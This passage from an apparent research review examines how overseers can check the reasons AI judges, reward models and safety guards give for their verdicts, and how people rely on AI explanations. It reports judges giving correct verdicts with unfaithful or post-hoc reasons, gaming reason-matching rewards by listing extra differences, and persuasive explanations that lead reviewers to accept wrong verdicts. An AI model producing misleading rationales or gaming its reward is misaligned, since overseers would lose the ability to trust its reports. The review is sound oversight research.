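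A moderation company could apply this by telling reviewers, before they open a message, that an auditor may ask how they reached their label. A comment box that appears without warning after they choose a label comes too late to affect how they read the message, and may mainly collect defences of the label. Reviewers will expect the box once they have seen it a few times, so advance warning should make the most difference for new staff and occasional audits. Reviewers also shouldn't know whether the auditor prefers strict or lenient decisions. Lerner and Tetlock warn that extra effort doesn't always improve judgment, and it can lead people to give weight to irrelevant details.

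Judges are used to giving reasons, but their reasons can still omit what influenced them. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied the strength of a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics, so they would have misled a reader about what influenced the decisions. With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain.

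## Stated reasons compared with expert reasons and written policy

An overseer can also compare a system's reasons with an outside standard. For LLM judges and reward models, the standard is usually a set of reasons from experts who compared the same two answers. For guard models, it is the written safety policy. Researchers make these comparisons mainly to find verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. A judge that picks the better answer because it has bullet points will choose wrongly when the worse answer has them instead, and a test that only counts right verdicts may not reveal this flaw.

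### Matching a judge's reasons with experts' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two chatbot answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 broke the experts' comments into separate points, keeping only specific faults. Each comparison had three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

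The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. Another model pairs the judge's reasons with the experts'. Each pair scores between 0, if the judge missed the point or put it too vaguely, and 1, if it made the same point with the same key details. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a broad complaint can't earn credit for several specific ones. The score for the whole test is

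rationale consistency = average of (total of the pair scores / number of expert reasons)

In one comparison, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose answer B, as the experts did. The table shows which of the experts' reasons each model gave.

| Expert reason | o3-mini | o3 |
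|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters, and B doesn't | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The reasons o3-mini gave for preferring B included its emojis and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". The model didn't count the characters, so it might have preferred B even if the ads had been longer.

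The example also shows that the score can be unfair to a sensible judge. The user didn't say whether the limit meant characters or words, and A's four ads contain only about 65 words in total. A judge that took the limit to mean words would find no violation and lose a point. The last expert reason is a fault in the winning answer, so it can't be why anyone preferred B. The score also doesn't measure whether the judge's other reasons are true. A judge that finds two of four expert reasons gets 0.5 whether the rest of its list is sound or invented.

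### How often right verdicts have poor reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4, which means they found fewer than two of the experts' reasons in a typical comparison. The verdicts of o3-mini were about as accurate as those of o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise almost as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its rationale consistency was much lower. These differences are probably real, because the scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the ranking was similar on creative writing judged by other annotators. The overall level of the scores is harder to interpret, because a second group of experts limited to five reasons might also miss many of the first group's points.

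The paper calls such cases "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and a judge that prefers an answer because of its emojis isn't doing that.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often AI judges reached the right verdict with a flawed critique. They counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't match those of human reviewers. This happened in 26% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the judge preferred an answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers factually correct, while the human reviewer had found historical errors in the rejected answer.

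The same models almost never reached the right answer to a maths problem with invalid working. A guess is rarely right in maths, where there are many possible wrong answers, but it is right half the time when a judge chooses between two texts. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. This is unsurprising because an argument for the worse answer will seldom match a reviewer's reasons for preferring the better one.

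Suppose a judge is right on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and its critiques are flawed for 30% of the right verdicts and all 250 of the wrong ones. Of the 475 flawed critiques, 53% would come with wrong verdicts, compared with 25% of all critiques. But to identify the flawed critiques by comparing them with expert reasons, an overseer needs expert reasons for every pair, and then she already has the experts' verdicts too. The comparison is therefore better suited to choosing or training a judge than to checking its routine verdicts.

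Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models were poor at spotting flawed critiques without expert reasons to compare them with. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 73% of the time on its own and about 92% of the time when it compared the critiques' main points with a human critique. GPT-5-mini improved from 49%, no better than chance, to 86%.

### Whether poor reasons predict worse results

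A judge whose reasons differ from the experts' might still judge well. Its reasons matter more if they predict mistakes on new data or poor results when another model is trained on its verdicts.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The share of right verdicts whose reasons missed the decisive point, which they call spurious correctness, was between 37% and 62% for RRM-32B and between 20% and 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then used each judge to train a copy of the same chat model. The reward rose steadily under both judges, but the model trained with RRM-32B became much worse at tasks such as science, coding and following instructions, while the other kept improving. As with Wu's reward models trained on swapped labels, accuracy did little to predict the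 damage. However, RRM-32B also differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, so its reasons may not be the cause.

Lai and colleagues therefore looked at seven judges together. For each one, they calculated the share of all verdicts that were right and had sound reasons:

sound verdicts = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, but 40.0% of those correct verdicts had flawed reasons, so it gave a correct verdict with sound reasons on 44.5% of comparisons. Across the seven judges, this share correlated with the average performance of the chat models trained with them at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

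Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. The published results for the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for sound verdicts and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Sound verdicts are still the better predictor on every benchmark, but six judges are too few to show by how much.

Training experiments provide stronger evidence, because they start from the same judge and change only the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if the verdict was correct and another model approved the reasons. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria, and apply the criteria before choosing. Its reward also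 required a correct verdict and rose with the number of reference reasons the judge found.

The table shows how each judge's reasons changed, measured on comparisons from HelpSteer3. The three papers used different scoring methods, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study and measure | Before | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
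| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B judge: spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

Reasons got worse in all three cases when training rewarded only the verdict, except that the spurious correctness of Lai and colleagues' smaller judge barely changed on this dataset (45.8% to 44.6%). In RightDiff, accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, while the share of reference reasons the judge found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought the training was going well.

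Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that after training on verdicts alone, reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other replaced better reasons. The share of such reasons rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that the judge often decides on a winner first and then praises it. It may also have stopped comparing answers because nothing rewarded it for doing so.

In two of the studies, judges that gave poorer reasons also gave less accurate verdicts on new data. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' training runs, the two versions of the judge chose the right answer about equally often. On two other benchmarks, though, the version rewarded for its reasons averaged 82.9% accuracy, while the version rewarded only for verdicts averaged 76.8%. A larger pair of judges scored 84.6% and 80.3%. In RightDiff, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% on one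 benchmark but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a judge. With the reward for reasons, accuracy was 86.1% on the first benchmark and 76.1% on RM-Bench.

In R-Align, rewarding reasons made little difference to the judges' accuracy, changing it by at most 0.6 points for the smaller judge and 3.9 for the larger compared with training on verdicts alone. Chat models trained by the judges rewarded for reasons still scored about two points higher, on average across eight benchmarks, than those trained by the verdict-only judges. The chat model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained gained seven points in creative writing and two points on other difficult requests, though the two-point gain could be chance. Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model successfully with RightDiff, but didn't compare it with one trained by their verdict-only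 judge.

In all these results, the better verdicts may come from the extra information in expert comments, whether or not the judge relies on the reasons it learned to write. The comments contain far more information than an "A" or "B" label, and the judges trained on verdicts alone never received them. This hardly matters to a developer choosing how to train a judge, but it does matter to an overseer who wants to treat good reasons as a sign that a particular verdict is sound.

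When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. Judges can also exploit a reward for matching by listing more differences. RightDiff normally listed 3.3 differences per pair, but it listed 8.1 when Chen and colleagues removed the limit on how many could earn credit.

### Reference reasons written by models

Because expert comments are scarce, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons for two of their three benchmarks, after telling it the right answer. These references are therefore post-commitment explanations too. Gemini 3 Pro also checked the judges' reasons against them. When it served as a judge itself, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge (1.6% to 5.6%).

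Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid justifications, but reply that other strong models mostly agree with the reference reasons. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled had spurious correctness of only 3.4% to 11.7%. But strong models may agree because they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

Chen and colleagues took more care to avoid reasons fitted to a verdict. The model that wrote their training examples wasn't given the correct verdict. When it drafted the criteria, it was given only the user's request and a list of differences between the two answers, not the answers themselves, so it couldn't easily design criteria to favour one of them. The researchers discarded examples that ended in the wrong verdict. However, a model also wrote the reference reasons for their final test, based on comparisons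 where the human annotators agreed.

### Checking a guard's reasons against its policy

When a guard has a written policy, overseers can check separately whether its reasons apply the policy correctly and whether its label follows from those reasons. Wang, Chu and colleagues used both checks to filter ConsisGuard's training examples and to test finished guards. Their policy divides eight kinds of risk into 25 categories, and another model scores each check out of 10.

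The guard that blocks every message containing "kill" would block the question about a frozen program. It would fail the first check because its reason (the message contains "kill") follows no sensible policy, but it would pass the second because the label follows from that reason. Wang, Chu and colleagues call it under-enforcement when a guard recognizes harm in its reasoning but still labels the message safe. In over-enforcement, the guard's reasons describe a harmless message but it labels the message unsafe.

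Both contradictions appeared in a guard trained on unfiltered examples, and filtering out inconsistent examples reduced such contradictions. When the researchers grouped messages by consistency score, the guard's labels were less accurate in the lower-scoring groups. An overseer could use this finding without expert reasons, since she would need only the policy, the message and the guard's output.

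Across different guards, consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. A guard can misread a message and still apply the policy correctly to its misreading. One version trained with another method scored higher than ConsisGuard for consistency on user requests (9.65 against 9.36), but its F1 score was slightly lower (80.7 against 81.6). Of two partly trained versions of a smaller guard, the one with the higher consistency score (8.53 against 8.20) had a much lower F1 score (74.1 against 80.6).

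ThinkGuard is the closest of these systems to a pure verdict-first design, because it gives its label before its critique. To produce its training data, Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model the correct label for each conversation and asked for a critique. In a sample output about avoiding subway fares, the label includes violence, and the DeepSeek model looks for a reason it applies. It first offers "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations", then settles on a better argument, that the answer helps someone commit theft. Training on such critiques gives a guard practice in defending a label it has been given.

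Training on critiques still seems to have improved ThinkGuard's labels. On one benchmark, 81.2% of its labels were correct, compared with 79.1% for a guard trained on labels alone and 78.1% for one trained to explain before labeling. Since the critique comes after the label, the improvement must have come from training. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the critiques apply the policy correctly or identify what produced the label.

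An overseer could run the ConsisGuard checks on ThinkGuard's critiques, but the second check would reveal less. A critique written to follow a label will usually agree with it, even when the label is wrong. LR-GUARD avoids this problem because its explainer doesn't receive the label. The first check is still useful. If the policy forbids threats and the critique cites only a rude word, the overseer has a reason to review the decision.

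### Testing highlighted phrases

A guard can also explain a label by pointing to words in the message. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe one such guard, ARBITER, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Like LR-GUARD's teacher, ARBITER compares a harmless and a harmful reading of a message before it decides. It then gives its label, followed for unsafe messages by a list of the phrases that made them unsafe.

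Highlighted phrases are easier to test than a paragraph of reasons. An overseer can delete them, run the guard again and see whether the label changes, then delete other phrases of similar length for comparison. If removing the highlighted phrase "kill him tonight" changes the label and removing "where does he park" doesn't, the label depended on the highlighted phrase. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's decisions rely on the phrases it cites.

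The researchers trained ARBITER on messages in which the unsafe words were already marked, so they could also compare its phrases with a reference. Agreement with the reference does not guarantee faithfulness, or vice versa. LEG, an earlier guard by Islam and Surdeanu, labels the message and marks the words behind the decision. Islam and colleagues describe LEG's phrases as faithful but say its ability to pick out the right words is limited. The keyword guard is an extreme case. If it highlighted "kill" in the question about the frozen program, deleting that word would change the label, although no annotator would mark it as harmful.

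### What carries over to verdict-first systems

Except for ThinkGuard, the judges and guards in the main experiments were trained or told to write their reasons before their verdicts. An overseer can use the same method to match reasons written after a verdict, but can't assume that the published rates will hold. A verdict-first judge has to explain only the answer it has already chosen, so it might be better or worse at finding the experts' reasons.

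A judge might also give good reasons that it never used. In the bridge example, a judge that always picks the shorter summary would choose A, which is correct here. When asked to explain, it might cite the wrong reopening month in B, which is exactly the experts' main reason. Its rationale consistency score would be perfect, but it would still choose the wrong summary whenever the shorter one contained the error. High rationale consistency shows that a judge can identify the points experts care about. To find out whether those points influenced the verdict, the overseer would need a counterfactual test, such as correcting the month in B.

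The same doubt applies to some of the reasons-first results, because reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 may have settled on a verdict before listing their first reason. Lai and colleagues report that judges with this kind of reasoning had fewer cases in which the verdict was right but the reasons were flawed. That was true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three benchmarks.

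Rewarding good reasons may also help less when the model gives them after its verdict, because they can then improve the verdict only by changing what the model learns in training. ThinkGuard scored two points higher than the guard trained on labels alone, which suggests that reasons can improve verdicts this way, but the comparison covers a single guard.

### When experts disagree

Matching needs an agreed list of reasons, and experts often don't agree. For their test on creative writing, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 comparisons and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The published scores therefore leave out many of the cases on which an overseer would most want help.

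Disagreements can also disappear within a single case. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Both answers discussed Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. One reviewer praised the second answer for naming the correct person. Another comment was that Hurd's first name was Douglas. Thatcher had a minister named Douglas Hurd, so this comment was correct and both answers had probably picked the wrong man. GPT-5 left both comments out of the final list, dismissing the one about Douglas as irrelevant. When GPT-5 later acted as a judge, it criticized the first answer for switching to Howe and mentioned Douglas Hurd, but it received no credit for that reason.

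An overseer could keep each expert's reasons separate and give the judge credit for matching any one expert. This would be fairer to judges with an unusual but defensible view. It would also make a high score easier to reach, so the overseer would need to score each expert against the others in the same way for comparison.

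## How human overseers use explanations

In practice, an overseer rarely has expert reasons to compare with a system's own. She sees a verdict and an explanation and has to decide whether to accept the verdict. Researchers study this decision by showing people AI verdicts with and without explanations and counting how often they reach the right answer. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any verdict helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong, so the average can mislead and the two cases need separate figures.

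### More agreement with right and wrong verdicts

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their scores.

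Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Also highlighting the words behind the verdict made no significant difference (88%). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

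For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer the AI might choose, including wrong ones. These arguments could not describe how the AI had reached its verdict, but they still made people more likely to follow it.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used explanations from GPT-3.5. These usually opened with the verdict ("Yes, the claim is true") and then gave reasons. Five groups of 16 people judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that each group judged correctly.

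| Help given | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |

People with explanations and people with passages had almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%), but those with explanations did much worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

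Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 were wrong. Readers with explanations would disagree with 35 of the wrong verdicts and 117 of the right ones. Readers with passages would disagree with 54 wrong and 189 right verdicts, and readers with no help would disagree with 49 wrong and 351 right ones. Compared with no help, explanations would nearly double the share of disagreements that are justified, from 12% to 23%, but readers would catch fewer errors. If the readers' answers replaced the AI's, accuracy would fall from 90% to 82% with explanations and 77% with passages. An overseer of a fairly accurate system should therefore treat a reader's disagreement as a reason to recheck the verdict. These rates come from difficult claims and a less accurate system, so real figures could differ.

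### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In Si's study, people who saw explanations also saw a verdict, while those who had no help or only passages did not, so the verdict alone may have caused some of the harm. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of verdicts by showing all 308 participants a verdict every time. They asked GPT-4o to explain why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so each explanation justified a verdict that the researchers had already chosen. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

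| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on wrong verdicts is low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The ratings are more telling evidence, since participants gave the justifications an average of 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An overseer who rated explanations this way and flagged the weak-looking ones would find no more errors than by picking cases at random. Explanations also made people less curious. For right answers without links, 71.4% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question when there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% when there was one.

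Some explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. People were more likely to reject a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such explanations. In Si's study, self-contradiction was also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation. An overseer could use software to look for contradictions, although a more capable model may produce fewer of them.

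Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether readers had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the average of the readers' accuracy in the four groups once they have seen the justification:

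verifiability = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time, because two of the groups contain only wrong answers.

More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. Training on people's preferences between answers also seemed to hide mistakes. After such training, one 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on wrong maths answers that readers had missed before seeing the justification. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes wrong answers sound better. Alternatively, a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

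Most of the readers in these tests were language models. In a check with 19 students, the students judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments in 152. The models in this study also wrote their justifications before their answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to verdict-first systems.

### Whether the reader can check

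Fok and Weld propose that only checkable explanations improve decisions. To support this, they tabulated whether people with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone in 29 earlier experiments. In the 24 experiments whose explanations didn't allow checking, no such gain could be credited to the explanations. In the other five, people and the AI together did beat both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, and later experiments are a fairer test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had been published. For example, they counted written reasons as checkable in a trivia quiz but not in Bansal's logic questions.

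*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, studies the task closest to an overseer's job. People checked the facts in sentences written by Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. Ten separate groups received different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time.

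People who worked alone were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, they scored 79.3% and 64.0%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they scored 86% on the sentences it got right but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong, with a score of about 45%, inferred from their overall accuracy of 69.8%. The quotations improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong, as Fok and Weld's proposal would predict.

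The way the researchers chose the explanations may have made them especially persuasive. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. Among the explanations supporting that verdict, they showed people the one that a reward model trained on human preferences scored highest. On these sentences, at least 38% of the usable runs had reached the opposite verdict. People therefore saw a polished case for one side, chosen after the verdict was settled. Neither showing the fact-checker's confidence score as well nor paying people a bonus for accuracy removed the harm.

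Quoted evidence didn't make checking quicker, however. Every kind of help increased the time people spent on each sentence, and quoted evidence was among the slowest to use. In Si's study, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages and 1.0 with explanations. They also spent about as long on correct explanations as on wrong ones, which suggests that they saved time by skipping the check. Quotations thus make a check possible for readers who are willing to spend the time.

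Many readers aren't willing to check evidence that is out of sight. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents one click away on the same page as the AI's verdict, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both for every claim. These participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

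| Shown with the verdict and confidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the explanations was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a real effect of a few points. Easy access to evidence may have prevented the harm seen in other studies. Explanations did make participants less likely to open all the documents, which 83% did without an explanation and 55% to 57% did with one. This difference could matter more in a job where a reviewer has 30 seconds per case instead of up to five minutes.

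### Arguments for both sides

Another way to discourage blind agreement is to show the best case for each verdict. In Si's study, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims GPT-3.5 got right. Jain and colleagues found no significant benefit over working alone, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Their two-sided version was twice as long as any other, and some people may have given up reading it.

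When a model can argue for any claim, readers have to decide which argument is better. When GPT-3.5 was asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, it repeated that ranking as though its evidence confirmed it, although he ranked fifth. But the model sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, and that helped readers. About 27% of their written accounts mentioned that both arguments supported the same answer.

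An overseer could use such failures without showing both arguments to every reviewer. If a guard labels a message unsafe, she could ask another model for the best case that it is safe. A weak case would be some evidence that the label is right, and a strong one would be a reason to review it. She would have to measure how much evidence either provides, because models differ in how readily they defend a false position.

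### Explanations that helped people catch errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. Participants answered ten LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. With explanations written by ChatGPT-5, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and participants' overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

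This fits Fok and Weld's proposal, but not their classification of Bansal's logic questions. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The same researchers also tested visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing picture in a pattern. On these puzzles, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability of each option, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Describing a pattern of shapes in words may give a reader little to check.

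Each condition had only 20 people, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% represents 16 more corrected errors out of 80. More than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected. The study also reused human-written arguments that Bansal and colleagues had found harmful when the AI was wrong, but people who saw them corrected 36.2% of errors, no fewer than people who saw only the answer. The effect on logic questions therefore remains uncertain.

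In another experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 people answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. If a company asks its reviewers whether explanations are useful, they may say yes even if the explanations don't improve their decisions.

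Zhu and colleagues also made errors easier to find in two ways. Comparing a maths solution with other attempts at the same problem, and pointing out where they disagreed, raised the verifiability score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each statement and mark doubtful ones raised it by 0.026 to 0.086. Both methods add information that the original justification lacked, so the reader is partly relying on a second opinion. Changing only the style, by rewriting justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language, had no reliable effect.

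### From volunteers to working reviewers

None of these experiments had people enforce a safety policy. It is easier to settle whether a remark about a spacecraft is true than whether a joke counts as harassment, and a web page can't settle the second question. Quotations from the policy and the message might help reviewers instead, but this would have to be tested. The AI systems in these studies were also wrong on between about a fifth and a half of the cases shown. Reviewers who see one error in 200 verdicts may check less carefully.

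The effect of explanations also depends on the reviewer's experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with people who had practised the task, unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for beginners. Quoted evidence no longer helped. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their overall accuracy, whereas its benefits and harms had roughly cancelled out for beginners. A company that tested an assistant on new reviewers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about experienced ones.

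Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work. The AI decided the cases where its confidence was high, and several people with quoted evidence decided the rest by majority vote. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This approach depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy, which many guards lack.

### Statements of reasons in the European Union

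Online platforms also produce explanations for their moderation decisions on a very large scale. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a company that restricts a user's post or account must send the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the rule and why the content breaks it, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission opened it in September 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

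Article 17 requires a platform to state the facts it relied on, which is a claim about what led to the decision, and to explain why the content breaks the rule, which is an argument for the decision. Suppose a platform uses the guard that blocks every message containing "kill", and tells each blocked user that the message broke the rule against violent threats. A user who asked how to kill a frozen program will see the mistake at once, but a researcher who reads the public entry can't, because the entry doesn't reproduce the message.

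Analyses of the database have found problems with how platforms report. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found some gains in transparency but described compliance as problematic, because the structure of the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion. *Record Sufficiency* notes that several studies found large differences between platforms in what they submit. If one platform reports far fewer removals for violence than another, it may host less violence, or it may file similar removals under a different heading.

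*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to try to recover the missing detail by matching the database's categories to the platforms' own terms and conditions. A user could then see which clause probably applied. But the language model didn't make the decision, so its match is one more plausible reason added afterwards, and the platform may have applied a different clause.

Standard wording is a related problem. If 10,000 removals carry the same sentence, an overseer can tell which rule the platform cited but not how the cases differ. The sentence may be true of nearly all of them, but it can't help anyone find the exceptions. An overseer with access to the full records could count the different explanations a platform gives under each rule, ignoring names and dates, and then check whether they reflect differences in the posts.

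Appeals are a more direct way to find errors. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 2% of the right ones. A perfect review would reverse 20 of the 38 appeals. That reversal rate of 53% is about five times the true error rate, yet the appeals would expose only a fifth of the errors. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) notes that large platforms must also report error rates for their automated moderation. Those rates are more useful if they come from a random sample of decisions than from appeals.

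Appeals also expose errors in only one direction. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that a significant proportion of students' appeals against AI grading led to revised grades, but a student whose mark is too high has little reason to appeal. In moderation, when a guard wrongly labels a harmful post safe, the platform doesn't restrict the post and so issues no statement of reasons. An overseer has to sample posts that stayed up to find those mistakes. For removals, she could compare the statements given for decisions that were later reversed with those given for decisions that survived review. If a reader can't tell the two sets apart, the statements don't help her choose which removals to recheck.

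## Asking a system to reconsider its verdict or report its errors

An appeal sends a decision to another reviewer, but an overseer can also go back to the system that made it. In the bridge example, she could ask the judge why it picked summary B, and it could give reasons without reconsidering its choice. She could ask it to compare the summaries again, which would produce a new verdict that may differ from the first. She could also ask whether it did anything wrong. An admission such as "I didn't check the dates against the article" would be a claim about how the judge did its work, and it could be true even if the verdict was right.

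### Counting mended and spoiled verdicts

Suppose a guard labels 100 messages and gets 80 right. The overseer asks it to reconsider every label, and it changes 16 of them. Eight of the changes correct errors and the other eight introduce new ones, so accuracy stays at 80%.

| | Label changed | Label kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Right at first | 8 | 72 | 80 |
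| All labels | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Share wrong at first | 50% | 14% | 20% |

The review left accuracy unchanged, so it is useless for correcting labels automatically, but it is a good way to choose which labels to recheck. Half of the 16 labels it changed were wrong to begin with, so a person who rechecks those messages will find eight errors, compared with about three in 16 random messages.

The balance between mending and spoiling depends on how accurate the system was at the start. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the relation, with A for the initial accuracy, M for the share of wrong answers mended and S for the share of right answers spoiled:

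change in accuracy = (1 − A) × M − A × S

For the guard, this is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. With the same M and S, a guard that was right 95% of the time would lose 7.5 points, because it has fewer wrong labels to fix and more right ones to spoil.

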